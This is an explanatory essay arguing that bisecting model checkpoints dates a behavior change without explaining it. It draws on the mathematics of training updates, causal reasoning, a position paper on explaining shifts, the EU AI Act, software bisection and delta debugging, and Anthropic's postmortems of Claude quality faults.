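# Why finding when an AI model changed does not explain the change

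## What a search through versions finds, and what an explanation needs

When a program that used to work stops working, its developers can search its history for the version that broke it. They test a version from the middle of the history, discard the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeat until a single change is left. This method is called bisection. In ordinary software, the change it finds is often short, such as ten altered lines in which a comparison that used to cover the last item of a list now leaves it out. Programmers call the difference between two versions a diff. A developer who reads a ten-line diff usually learns both when the fault came in and why.

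Developers of AI models can run the same search over saved copies of a model. The search ends at two neighboring copies, one without the behavior in question and one with it. But the diff between those copies is a list of billions of small changes to numbers, and nobody can find the cause by reading it. The developers therefore know which two versions the behavior appeared between, but not what caused it.

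### What lies between two checkpoints

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text using a very large set of numbers called weights (or parameters). The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them step by step. At each step, the program measures how badly the model does on a group of training examples, called a batch, and changes the weights slightly in a way that should improve the result. It periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. The version that a company puts into use is called a release. A release includes a checkpoint, standing instructions to the model, the software that serves its answers, and various settings, so two releases can behave differently even if their weights are identical.

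Models are trained in several stages, each with a different goal. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers with one marked better, and makes the better kind more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers (rollouts), a program or another model scores them (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually call the stages after pretraining "post-training", though some now put a "mid-training" stage in between.

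All of these stages share one form. Write θₜ for the weights at step t, Bₜ for the batch and sₜ for the optimizer state, which is explained below. Then

```
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − u(Bₜ, θₜ, sₜ)
```

where u is the step that the training algorithm computes. The optimizer state is a memory of past updates. AdamW, a widely used algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of recent gradients (the gradient measures how the error would change if that weight moved a little) and one of their squares. It computes each step from those averages, so a batch goes on pushing the weights for a while after the program has finished with it.

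The difference between a checkpoint at step m and a later one at step n is the sum of the steps between them:

```
θₙ − θₘ = −[ u(Bₘ, θₘ, sₘ) + u(Bₘ₊₁, θₘ₊₁, sₘ₊₁) + … + u(Bₙ₋₁, θₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁) ]
```

This has one entry per batch, but each entry depends on θₜ and sₜ, which all the earlier batches shaped, so it can't be read as that batch's contribution alone. Removing batch k leaves the earlier entries unchanged, but the program has to compute every later entry at weights and a state that the original run never reached.

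Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and trains on two batches, each of which moves the weight halfway from its current value to 8. The first batch moves it from 0 to 4 and the second from 4 to 6, so the logged steps are 4 and 2, which add up to the whole change of 6. Without the first batch, the second would move the weight from 0 to 4. Removing the first batch therefore lowers the final weight by 2, although its logged step was 4. Removing only the second batch also lowers the final weight by 2. These two effects add up to 4, and the remaining 2 belongs to neither batch in particular.

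### The search, worked on a real model

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published enough about one of its models to allow the same exercise at full scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest model in the family, the 375B, has 379.167 billion weights. The team pretrained it for 450,000 steps on batches of 33,554,432 tokens (4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens each). It saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that it could rewind the run when something went wrong.

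That makes 1,800 checkpoints. Each test halves the range, so the search takes 11 tests (the base-2 logarithm of 1,800 is about 10.8, rounded up). But the team deleted older checkpoints to save space, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. The table shows the calculation for both spacings and for a run that saved every step.

| Checkpoint spacing | Checkpoints | Tests needed | Steps left | Tokens left |
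|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps (usually kept) | 90 | 7 | 5,000 | 168 billion |
| 250 steps (as first written) | 1,800 | 11 | 250 | 8.4 billion |
| 1 step (hypothetical) | 450,000 | 19 | 1 | 34 million |

Eleven tests narrow 15 trillion tokens to 8.4 billion, but that is still about a million passages of text, and a comparison of the two checkpoints covers 379 billion weights however close together they are. Saving every step would take some 341 million gigabytes for the weights alone, at the final model's 758 gigabytes per checkpoint. A developer who still had the optimizer state and the order of the data could locate the change just as precisely by replaying one interval and saving each step of it. Even a single step involves 4,096 passages, and their effect depends on weights shaped by all the earlier batches.

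The table also applies only if the behavior is absent up to some point and present from then on. If the behavior comes and goes, or the test is noisy, the search can continue in the wrong half of the versions.

A model's versions do not always form a single line. The K2 Team trained five RL experts from one mid-training checkpoint, each for its own domain, and then merged their weights into one model. Someone who first saw a behavior in the merged model would have five histories to search, and might not find it in any of them if the merging produced it.

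The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, jumped at the boundary between the two phases of the 375B's pretraining. It averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2. The jump can be dated without bisection. But at the boundary the team changed the mixture of training text, discarded the optimizer state, and restarted the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps) from near zero. The report warns that loss levels on different data are not directly comparable, so part of the jump may mean only that the new text is harder to predict. Because all of these changes happened at once, the date doesn't show how much each one contributed to the jump.

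### Four questions

A person who asks why a model changed may want any of four things:

- When did the behavior appear? The answer is a pair of versions, and bisection can supply it.
- What in training made the difference? It could be a set of examples, a reward signal, a setting, or the order in which things came. Training data attribution, the practice of estimating which training examples made a model behave as it does, produces suspects. A retraining test can check them: developers train again from the same checkpoint with one thing changed and see whether the behavior changes too.
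- What inside the model carries the behavior? Here researchers use model diffing, which means comparing the internal workings of two models to find what differs.
- Would it happen again in another run? Training involves random choices, which a number called the seed fixes. Runs that differ only in the seed show how much of a result is luck.

Someone can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. A company might establish that a certain reward signal made its chatbot flatter people without knowing which internal components produce the flattery. Researchers might find a pattern of internal activity that switches a behavior on and off but not know which data produced that pattern. Which answer matters most depends on the job. Developers planning the next training run mainly need to know the cause in training, while someone repairing an existing model without retraining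 it has more use for the mechanism.

### Causes as what would change the outcome

Answering the question about training requires identifying a cause, and showing that one event came before another is not enough to do that. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, John Stuart Mill listed the inference from "after this" to "because of this" among the fallacies. He also described a comparison that does support a causal conclusion, the Method of Difference, which needs two cases alike in everything except one circumstance. In his schematic example, circumstances B and C give results b and c, and adding A gives a, b and c. A is then the cause of a, or at least an indispensable part of the cause.

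Bisection has this form. The earlier checkpoint corresponds to B and C, the later one has A as well, and the behavior is a. Dating the change therefore shows that the training in the interval, applied to the weights as they stood, caused the behavior. But in the K2-Horizon case, A is 250 batches taken together, and the method cannot distinguish among them.

Modern work on causation turns Mill's comparison into a question about experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* associates this approach with the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and describes it as holding that C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. For example, barometer readings correlate with storms because air pressure affects both. Moving the needle by hand, without regard to the pressure, would not bring on a storm, so the reading does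 not cause storms.

Changing C "in the right way" means making a "surgical" change, one that can affect E only by way of C. In the encyclopedia's example of a change that fails this condition, patients in a drug trial recover because an experimenter has given them something, while the drug itself does nothing. Retraining a model without a suspect batch has a similar problem, because deleting the batch also shortens the run by a step and moves every later batch to an earlier place in the schedule. A cleaner test replaces the batch with an unremarkable one of the same size, starts from the same weights and optimizer state, and leaves the rest in order.

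Even a clean test may show only whether a cause was necessary or only whether it was sufficient. A cause is necessary if the behavior would not have appeared without it, and sufficient if adding it is enough to produce the behavior. In the toy model above, suppose that some behavior appears once the weight passes 3. The weight ends at 6 with both batches, at 4 with either one alone, and at 0 with neither. Each batch is sufficient and neither is necessary, so removing them one at a time would seem to show that neither contributed. If the threshold is 5 instead, both batches are necessary and neither is sufficient. A team that removes a suspect dataset and still finds the behavior has shown that the dataset was not necessary in that run, but the dataset may still have contributed a good deal to the behavior. Sufficiency always depends on the starting point. Mill counted the whole set of conditions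 as the cause, and in training those conditions include the weights the batch acted on.

### Ten requirements for explaining a shift

In a recent position paper, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) try to write down such standards for language models. They treat a model's history as a sequence of versions, each made from the last by an intervention such as fine-tuning or a new prompt. A behavioral shift occurs where a chosen measure moves by more than a set threshold. In their invented example, three successive versions of a medical assistant tell users to seek immediate help in 85%, 90% and 20% of urgent cases. With a threshold of 10 points, the shift lies between the last two versions. Ciaperoni and colleagues don't consider the shift explained once it has been located, and they list ten things they ask of an explanation.

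| Requirement | What it asks for | Question it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | The same prompts, probes and settings for both versions | All four |
| Localization | The layers or components where the change sits | What inside the model |
| Contrastive relevance | Differences that go with the shift, as opposed to those that appear even when behavior is stable | What inside the model |
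| Robustness | The same explanation under reworded prompts and other seeds | Whether it would recur |
| Specificity | A placebo that rules out the general effects of further training | What in training |
| Causal verifiability | A hypothesis that an intervention could refute | What inside the model |
| Operability | Something developers can change to reverse the shift with little other damage | What in training or inside |
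| Onset localization | When the explanatory factors first emerge across checkpoints | When |
| Traceability | A link from each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it | Record-keeping |
| Clarity and calibrated claims | Correlations kept apart from results of interventions | Record-keeping |

Dating the change is thus one of the ten items, and it requires more than bisection provides. Onset localization dates the mechanism behind the shift, and that mechanism may emerge before, with or after the behavior. The paper proposes doing this by training the same simple classifiers on the internal activity of every checkpoint and mapping where the relevant information first appears. Its worked example only compares a model before and after fine-tuning.

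That example starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with half a billion weights. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned it on bad medical advice and tested it on 93 descriptions of urgent situations. The share of answers recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. As a placebo, they fine-tuned a second copy with identical settings on correct medical advice, and its rate did not change significantly. The comparison is close to Mill's because the two copies had the same starting model, training method and subject, but differed in the quality of the advice. It supports the claim that this quality mattered, and that fine-tuning on medical text did not cause the fall by itself. Three fine-tuning runs with different seeds ended between 8.6% and 10.8%, which suggests that the result recurs, though three runs is a small number.

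Ciaperoni and colleagues tested causation with activation patching. While the fine-tuned model wrote an answer, they replaced its internal values at the third-to-last layer with those of the original model. The rate of urgent-care advice rose by 11.8 points, about two thirds of what it had lost. The reverse swap lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points, and patching an early layer brought no significant recovery. This is interventional evidence, but it seems weaker as evidence of where the change occurred. A layer so near the end receives the results of nearly everything before it, so restoring the original's values there should bring back much of the original's behavior regardless of which layers fine-tuning changed. The researchers acknowledge this for the last layer, where they call the recovery trivial. In three larger models, their first similarity measure selected that layer,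 so they had to switch to another measure. For the largest model, with 14 billion weights, the second measure also selected the last layer, and they used the third-to-last for comparability.

They also tried training data attribution. For one harmful answer, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by how closely the direction of the weight change each would produce matched the direction that would make the answer more likely. The top example described possible heart-attack symptoms and advised the reader to relax. Most of the other nine in the top ten also gave advice that would delay urgent care. The paper rightly calls this evidence correlational. An example can push the weights toward an answer that doesn't depend on it, as either batch in the toy model shows. Only retraining without those examples would test whether the answer depends on them.

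A further experiment shows how a placebo can prevent an unsupported explanation. The researchers added the clause "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent description and looked only at the text output of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the copy trained on bad medical advice hardly changed. A placebo copy trained on creative writing also showed no significant rise, so the paper does not conclude that the bad advice destroyed the model's sensitivity to the wording. It is not clear that the placebo had lost any sensitivity either, because the 95% intervals for the clause's effect overlap substantially, running from 2.2 to 17.2 points in the original model and from −4.3 to 12.9 in the placebo.

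Ciaperoni and colleagues answer three objections to their program, one of which is that comparing behavior before and after an update is enough. They reply that evaluation only describes a shift, and that nobody can anticipate the next one or target a remedy without knowing the mechanism. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test whether explaining one shift helps predict another. An operator who only wants the old behavior back may well need nothing more than the date of the change and a copy of the previous release.

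They are more convincing when they argue that existing tools for explaining a single model are not enough. Of the 20 internal features that changed most in the small Qwen model, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active features of the fine-tuned model. Anyone who studied only the fine-tuned model would have missed what training had suppressed. They answer the objection that researchers already compare models by saying that these comparisons lack common criteria. For instance, a similarity measure can show where two models differ without showing that the difference is related to the behavior.

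### What the EU AI Act asks for

The paper also gives a legal reason for this. It argues that regulations in several jurisdictions now require providers to show what changed after a substantial modification and to explain in detail what caused any serious incident. Its main example is the EU AI Act, whose text only partly supports this claim.

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act, as worded before this year's amendments, requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. *Recital 128* explains that this means a change that may affect the system's compliance, or a change of intended purpose. The assessment covers whether the modified system meets the rules, and the article does not require an explanation of why its behavior changed. *Annex IV*, also as worded before the amendments, comes a little closer to requiring one, because the provider's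 technical file must describe the training methods and data, along with "relevant changes" over the system's lifetime. But a provider could complete that file without knowing which of its changes had which effect.

*Article 73*, on serious incidents, requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in most cases within 15 days of learning of the incident. Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the malfunction must likewise be a cause, or a likely cause, of the harm, and "unexpected system behaviour" is an example of a malfunction. A provider could meet that test by linking the system to the harm, without tracing the behavior back to anything in training. But the article also requires providers to investigate, and it forbids them to alter the system in ways that could affect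 a later evaluation of the causes before they have told the authorities. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The rules for general-purpose models give the paper's reading its best support. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis when they report a serious incident. Signing the code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by other means. The request also applies only to serious incidents, so a change in behavior that harms nobody would not trigger it. In their appendix, Ciaperoni and colleagues offer their sample report as a candidate standard and state that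 it does not establish legal compliance.

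## A bug in ordinary software, where the difference can be read

Most programmers keep a program's history in Git, which stores each change as a commit containing the altered lines, the author, the date and a short description. Git has a built-in command for bisection, `git bisect`.

Suppose a feature worked in version 1.0 but fails now, and commit 637 of the 1,000 since then broke it. The developer marks the current version as bad and version 1.0 as good. Git then restores the files to their state after a commit near the middle. The developer builds that version, tries the feature and types `git bisect good` or `git bisect bad`, and Git picks the next commit to test.

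| Test | Commit tested | Result | Possible first bad commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | good | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | bad | 501–750 |
| 3 | 625 | good | 626–750 |
| 4 | 687 | bad | 626–687 |
| 5 | 656 | bad | 626–656 |
| 6 | 640 | bad | 626–640 |
| 7 | 632 | good | 633–640 |
| 8 | 636 | good | 637–640 |
| 9 | 638 | bad | 637–638 |
| 10 | 637 | bad | 637 |

Some versions don't compile, for reasons unrelated to the bug. The developer can type `git bisect skip`, and Git tries a nearby commit. Skipping 687 would barely affect the search, because 686 would serve as well. Skipping 636 is worse, because it is next to the commit that introduced the bug. According to Git's documentation, the search then can't determine which of the two commits was the first bad one. A developer can also automate the search with a script that marks each version as good, bad or untestable.

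The method assumes that every test result is correct. The Linux kernel documentation's *Bisecting a regression* warns that a single wrong answer sends the rest of the search "totally off course". If the developer had mistakenly marked commit 625 as bad, the search would have moved to commits 501–625. The remaining seven or so tests would all have come back good, and Git would have named commit 625 as the source of the bug, even though it wasn't.

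The search also assumes that the history switches only once from good to bad. Suppose the bug came in with commit 300, went away with commit 400 and returned with commit 637. The test at 500 passes, and the search ends at 637 as before. Commit 637 did bring the bug back, but the developer learns nothing about commit 300, which may contain the original mistake.

### Reading the change and undoing it

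At this point the developer knows only when the change happened, as someone searching through checkpoints would. The developer learns why the program fails by reading the commit. Zeller (1999) gives an example in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* from DDD, a graphical front end for debuggers. Version 3.1.2 crashed if a user started it with the name of a file that did not exist, while version 3.1.1 had only shown an error message. An automated search took 12 tests and 58 minutes to find the responsible change, which replaced one expression. The old code read the search path for Java classes from a system setting. The new code got it from a part of DDD called `source_view`, which the program did not set up until later.

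This explains more than the date does. DDD looked for a Java class only when its argument was not a file name, so a developer who has read the change can predict which arguments will cause a crash. The developer can also see that setting up `source_view` earlier would fix the crash without going back to the old code.

The hypothesis still needs a test. The Linux kernel documentation recommends undoing only the suspect commit on top of the latest code and checking whether the bug disappears. This is close to an ideal case of Mill's Method of Difference, since the two versions differ in one commit. It isn't always possible, because later commits may depend on the suspect one. A successful revert shows that the commit made the difference, but doesn't confirm the developer's explanation of how. In the DDD case, the developer could test that explanation by setting up `source_view` earlier and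 checking whether the crash goes away.

### When the diff is too long to read

Zeller's main example involves a much larger difference. DDD sends commands to GDB, the GNU debugger, and reads its replies. After GDB moved from version 4.16 to 4.17, DDD stopped passing a user's arguments to the program being debugged. The two releases differed in 178,000 lines, and Zeller had no record of the separate commits between them.

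Zeller's method, delta debugging, searches through the parts of a diff, whereas bisection searches through versions in order. C is the set of all the changes, and the program passes the test with none of them applied and fails with all of them applied. In the procedure below, c is the set of changes still being searched, and r is a set of changes that stay applied during the search. The procedure starts with c = C and r empty.

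```
dd(c, r):
    if c is a single change:    return c
    split c into halves c1 and c2
    if test(c1 ∪ r) fails:      return dd(c1, r)
    if test(c2 ∪ r) fails:      return dd(c2, r)
    otherwise:                  return dd(c1, c2 ∪ r) ∪ dd(c2, c1 ∪ r)
```

The last line handles failures that need a combination of changes. Suppose there are eight changes and the program fails only when 3 and 6 are both applied. It passes with only 1–4 applied, and also with only 5–8. The procedure keeps 5–8 applied while it searches 1–4, and finds 3. Then it keeps 1–4 applied while it searches 5–8, and finds 6. This takes seven tests. When a single change causes the failure, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of changes. In the worst case, where the failure needs every change, the procedure takes fewer than two tests per change.

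Many combinations of code changes do not compile, so testing them gives no result. When this happens, an extended version of the procedure splits the changes into more, smaller groups. It tests each group alone, and also all the changes except that group, because a version close to the old or the new release is more likely to work.

Zeller's program divided the GDB diff into 8,721 pieces. Rebuilding GDB took about six minutes each time, so trying the pieces one by one would have taken 37 days. The first run grouped the pieces at random, and most of its first 457 tests gave no clear result. Test 458 isolated a group of 36 pieces, and 12 more tests found the piece that caused the failure. The whole run took 48 hours. A second run grouped pieces that came from the same directory or file, or that mentioned the same variables or functions, and took 289 tests and 20 hours.

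Both runs ended at the same line. Someone had changed "arguments" to "argument list" in a description of one of GDB's settings. GDB used that text in a reply, and DDD could not parse the new wording. Once the search had reduced 178,000 lines to one, someone who knew DDD could read that line and see why DDD had failed. Zeller calls the new wording grammatically correct, so it is not obvious that the fault was in GDB. He undid the change as an immediate fix, and DDD later got an update that let it work with the new version.

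### Whether a weight difference can be taken apart

The difference between two checkpoints is also too long to read. Delta debugging could work on it only if it can be split into parts that can be applied separately. Even then, the method is guaranteed to find a smallest set of responsible changes only under three conditions, which Zeller calls consistency, monotony and unambiguity.

Consistency means that every combination of changes gives a clear test result. Weights seem to meet this requirement, because a developer can take the earlier checkpoint, copy in the later values for some of its layers, and always get a model that runs. But the combined model may write garbled text, which is easier to miss than a failed compile. Garbled text would not show the behavior under investigation, so a careless test would record it as a pass.

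Monotony means that adding changes to a set that makes the program fail never makes it pass again. Training doesn't ensure this, because changes in one layer may partly cancel those in another. Unambiguity means that no two separate sets of changes each cause the failure, but a model might well carry the same behavior in more than one place. When these two conditions do not hold, Zeller's basic procedure still finds a set of changes that causes the failure, though perhaps not the smallest one. If the behavior depends on small changes spread over most of the weights, that set will include most of the weights.

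Splitting the difference by training step has the advantage that each part corresponds to a batch of data, but the result can still mislead. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the logged steps were 4 and 2, and the behavior appears above 3. Adding only the first step gives a weight of 4, which produces the behavior, while adding only the second gives 2, which does not. Delta debugging would therefore identify the first batch as the cause and rule out the second, although training on either batch alone was enough to produce the behavior.

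Applying parts of a weight difference can therefore help show which parts of the model carry a behavior, but it is a poor guide to what in training caused that behavior. To find the cause, developers could run the same procedure over the training data, retraining on a different part of it for each test. Zeller's second search needed 289 tests, each with about six minutes of rebuilding. A search of that length would be practical for a short fine-tuning run on a small model, but infeasible for pretraining a large one.

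### Commits that expose an older bug

Even in ordinary software, the first bad commit may not contain the fault. In *Re*, a message to the Linux kernel developers' mailing list, Darwish (2019) reported that a laptop no longer finished starting up under a test version of Linux 5.3. Bisection led to a commit that grouped small disk reads to make them more efficient. Undoing that commit always fixed the problem.

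The kernel makes random numbers partly from the unpredictable timing of events such as disk activity, and the laptop was stuck because too little of this randomness had built up. Darwish suspected that fewer disk operations had produced less randomness. Starting a program early on to supply randomness from another source also fixed the problem, with the disk commit still in place. This test supports the explanation in a way that reverting the commit could not, since the revert would have worked whatever the mechanism was.

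Linux's creator, Torvalds (2019), removed the commit just before the release, although he wrote in *Linux 5.3* that it "wasn't actually buggy". It worked so well that it exposed a real bug in an unrelated part of the system, which had been there all along without causing trouble. He removed the commit because the kernel has a rule against breaking things that work for users, whichever piece of code is at fault. He hoped to put it back once developers had agreed on how to handle the older bug.

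Both the disk commit and the older bug were necessary for the failure. Bisection could find only the commit, because the older bug was present in every version it tested. A search through checkpoints has the same limitation. If early training data left a model with a tendency that stayed hidden until a later stage brought it out, the search will date the change to the later stage.

### How often the search names the wrong commit

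The best figures come from syzbot, a Google system that runs randomly generated programs on the Linux kernel to find crashes, then bisects the ones it can reproduce. In *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the bisection results for 1,070 syzbot bugs with the commits that developers had named as the origin when they fixed each bug. Only a third of the results were correct. More than 80% of the failures occurred because crashes did not recur reliably or because syzbot had trouble telling one bug from another. Correct results helped developers fix bugs sooner.

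Bursey, Sendner and colleagues, in *Meerkat*, report a similar success rate of 35% and trace some of the errors in detail. In one case, the test program triggered a bug by making the 20th request for memory fail. Syzbot's search ended at a merge that, among other things, had removed an earlier memory request. The bug existed before the merge, but triggering it then would have required the 21st request to fail, so syzbot had found the point at which its test began to work. In another case, syzbot ran into unrelated crashes and followed them back to the oldest release it tests. The researchers' own tool, which checks that each crash matches the original and adapts the test programs to older versions, found the right commit for 58% of 150 bugs.

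These figures describe an automatic system working on difficult crashes, and a careful developer with a reliable test should do much better. They also depend on what counts as correct. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) reports that plain bisection at Google was right about 96.1% of the time when a commit had broken a test. But a result counted as right if repeated runs showed the test passing just before the commit and failing at that commit and after it. By that standard the Linux disk commit would be correct, because the behavior changed there. In the syzbot studies, a correct result had to identify where the bug came from, which is harder.

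### Tests that fail at random

About 40% of the 13,600 test failures in Henderson and colleagues' data had no responsible commit because the tests had failed by chance. Programmers call such tests flaky, and a programmer who starts a bisection from a chance failure is searching for a commit that doesn't exist.

Google's answer is to keep a probability for every commit, and one more for the possibility that no commit is to blame. Each result then raises or lowers these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Write f for the chance that the test fails on a good version. If commit j is the culprit, the chances for a test run at version i are:

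```
            i before j      i at or after j
P(fail)         f                 1
P(pass)       1 − f               0
```

The program multiplies each commit's probability by the entry for the observed result, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It next tests the commit at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. This raised accuracy only slightly, to about 97.5%, when there was a real culprit, and the gain was larger when there was no culprit.

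The zero in the table is correct only if a broken version never passes. That assumption would be wrong for most AI model behavior, which may show up in some answers and not in others. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) drops the assumption and mentions an AI system whose pass rate on an evaluation fell from 95% to 75%. Suppose a developer ran that evaluation once on each version in the ten-test search above, labeling the version "good" if it passed and "bad" if it failed. Each of the six bad versions would have a 75% chance of getting the wrong label, and each of the four good ones a 5% chance. All ten labels would be right in about one search out of 5,000.

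The post's worked example has four commits, each equally likely to be the culprit, and a test that fails 20% of the time before the change and 80% of the time after it. If the test fails at the second-oldest commit, the tool multiplies the probability of each of the two oldest commits by 0.8 and each of the two newest by 0.2. After rescaling, the two oldest have a probability of 40% each and the two newest 10% each. No single result rules out a commit, and the search continues until one commit has most of the probability. The tool can also estimate the two failure rates during the search.

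hauntsaninja lists the assumptions that remain, among them that there is only one change and that the user knows an old version with the original behavior. A rate that drifts gradually over many checkpoints would break the first of these, and no number of repeated runs would repair that.

### When the measurement changed

Bursey and colleagues found 13 cases in which the developers themselves had named the wrong commit as the origin of a bug. Often they had named the commit that added the check for the bug. That commit had only made an older fault visible.

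A measurement can also show a problem that isn't there. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a case from a large video platform. The paper's system repairs faults in the records that link each user request to the work it triggers across thousands of small services. On June 11, 2026, the owner of one service saw its reported response time rise by about 300% during the rollout of an update and rolled the update back.

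The update had also brought in a newer version of a library that records how long requests take. The library timed its own periodic calls as if they were incoming requests and added their durations to the same statistic as real traffic. The owner had the date right, but rolling back the update would have removed either a rise caused by these calls or a real slowdown, so it could not have shown which one had occurred.

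Test environments that served no traffic settled the question, because the two explanations predicted different results there. After a later change removed the library and recorded the periodic calls separately, those environments stopped reporting these measurements. They had no requests to serve slowly, so the earlier readings must have come from the library's own calls.

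## Chatbot faults that lay outside the weights

In August 2025, Claude got worse for some users, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the decline to parts of the release other than the model's weights. Daily chatbot users sometimes report such declines, but Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that these complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He adds that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

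### What a release contains besides weights

When a user sends a message, the product's software assembles the text the model will receive. It puts the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the message and adds the earlier turns of the conversation. It also passes settings, such as how much reasoning the model should write before it answers. A router then chooses a server for the request.

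On the server, the weights turn the text into a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process then repeats. A compiler translates the code for these steps into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

The sampling step shows how much damage a fault outside the weights can do. Claude uses top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest number k of them for which

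```
p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ P
```

where P is typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose the four likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and P is 0.99. The program keeps the first three and nearly always picks the first. If a bug drops the first token from the list, the program has to choose among the other three, and picks the second 60% of the time. The weights computed the right probabilities, but the user gets a token that should have been rare.

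### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are models in the Claude family.

| Fault | Began | What it did | Requests affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Sent short requests to servers meant for very long texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From September 4 |
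| Corrupted output | August 25 | Gave high probability to tokens that should be rare | Some for Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | By September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | August 25 or 26 | Sometimes dropped the likeliest token | Some for Haiku 3.5, possibly some for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From September 4 |

The second fault produced the most obvious symptoms. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with plain syntax errors. The misrouting was harder to recognize, because users only saw worse answers than usual. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The router tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

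Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers. The change worsened an existing fault by sending many more requests to the wrong servers, where a few had been going since August 5. A search for the date when users became unhappy would therefore have turned up August 29, more than three weeks after the misrouting began. Anthropic did not at first connect the complaints to the change. The other two faults had started only days before August 29, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that each fault produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates".

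A bisection would also have needed many tests. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a developer needs to start about 370 separate conversations for a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server would never have found the fault. Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

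Anthropic does not name a specific test that identified the misrouting. It says it developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and will now run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. For the corrupted output, it found and rolled back a faulty configuration of its TPU servers, then added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

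The postmortem describes the third fault in the most detail. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, was zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation records the maximum as 0.4010 and the next keeps only tokens whose rounded probability reaches it, the top token is dropped. Engineers added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, they released a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

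The workaround had been hiding another bug. The program used a fast method called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens. This method should make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but in some configurations it returned completely wrong results. Whether this happened could depend on which operations ran just before or after, and even on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Like the Linux disk commit, the rewrite exposed an older bug somewhere else.

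Engineers isolated the bug with a short program that reproduced it on a TPU and gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Since the calculation was the same on both, the fault had to lie in how it ran on the TPU. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so this cause was only suspected for that model, and Anthropic rolled back the change there only as a precaution.

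Anthropic also had to revise its account. On September 9, it listed two bugs in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and named Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as the models affected by the token-selection bug. Three days later, it added Opus 3 after users reported problems that matched the bug. Better records of where each complaint came from would have helped. When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, it proposed in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* linking user feedback to the group of servers and the hardware that had handled the request.

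### A setting and a lost memory in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again complained for weeks about Claude Code, and Fortune (2026) reports that several said they had canceled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. The weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

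One of the changes was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because, at high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 after users objected. The software had worked as intended, so there was no bug to find. A user who suspected the setting could check by raising it and retrying the same task.

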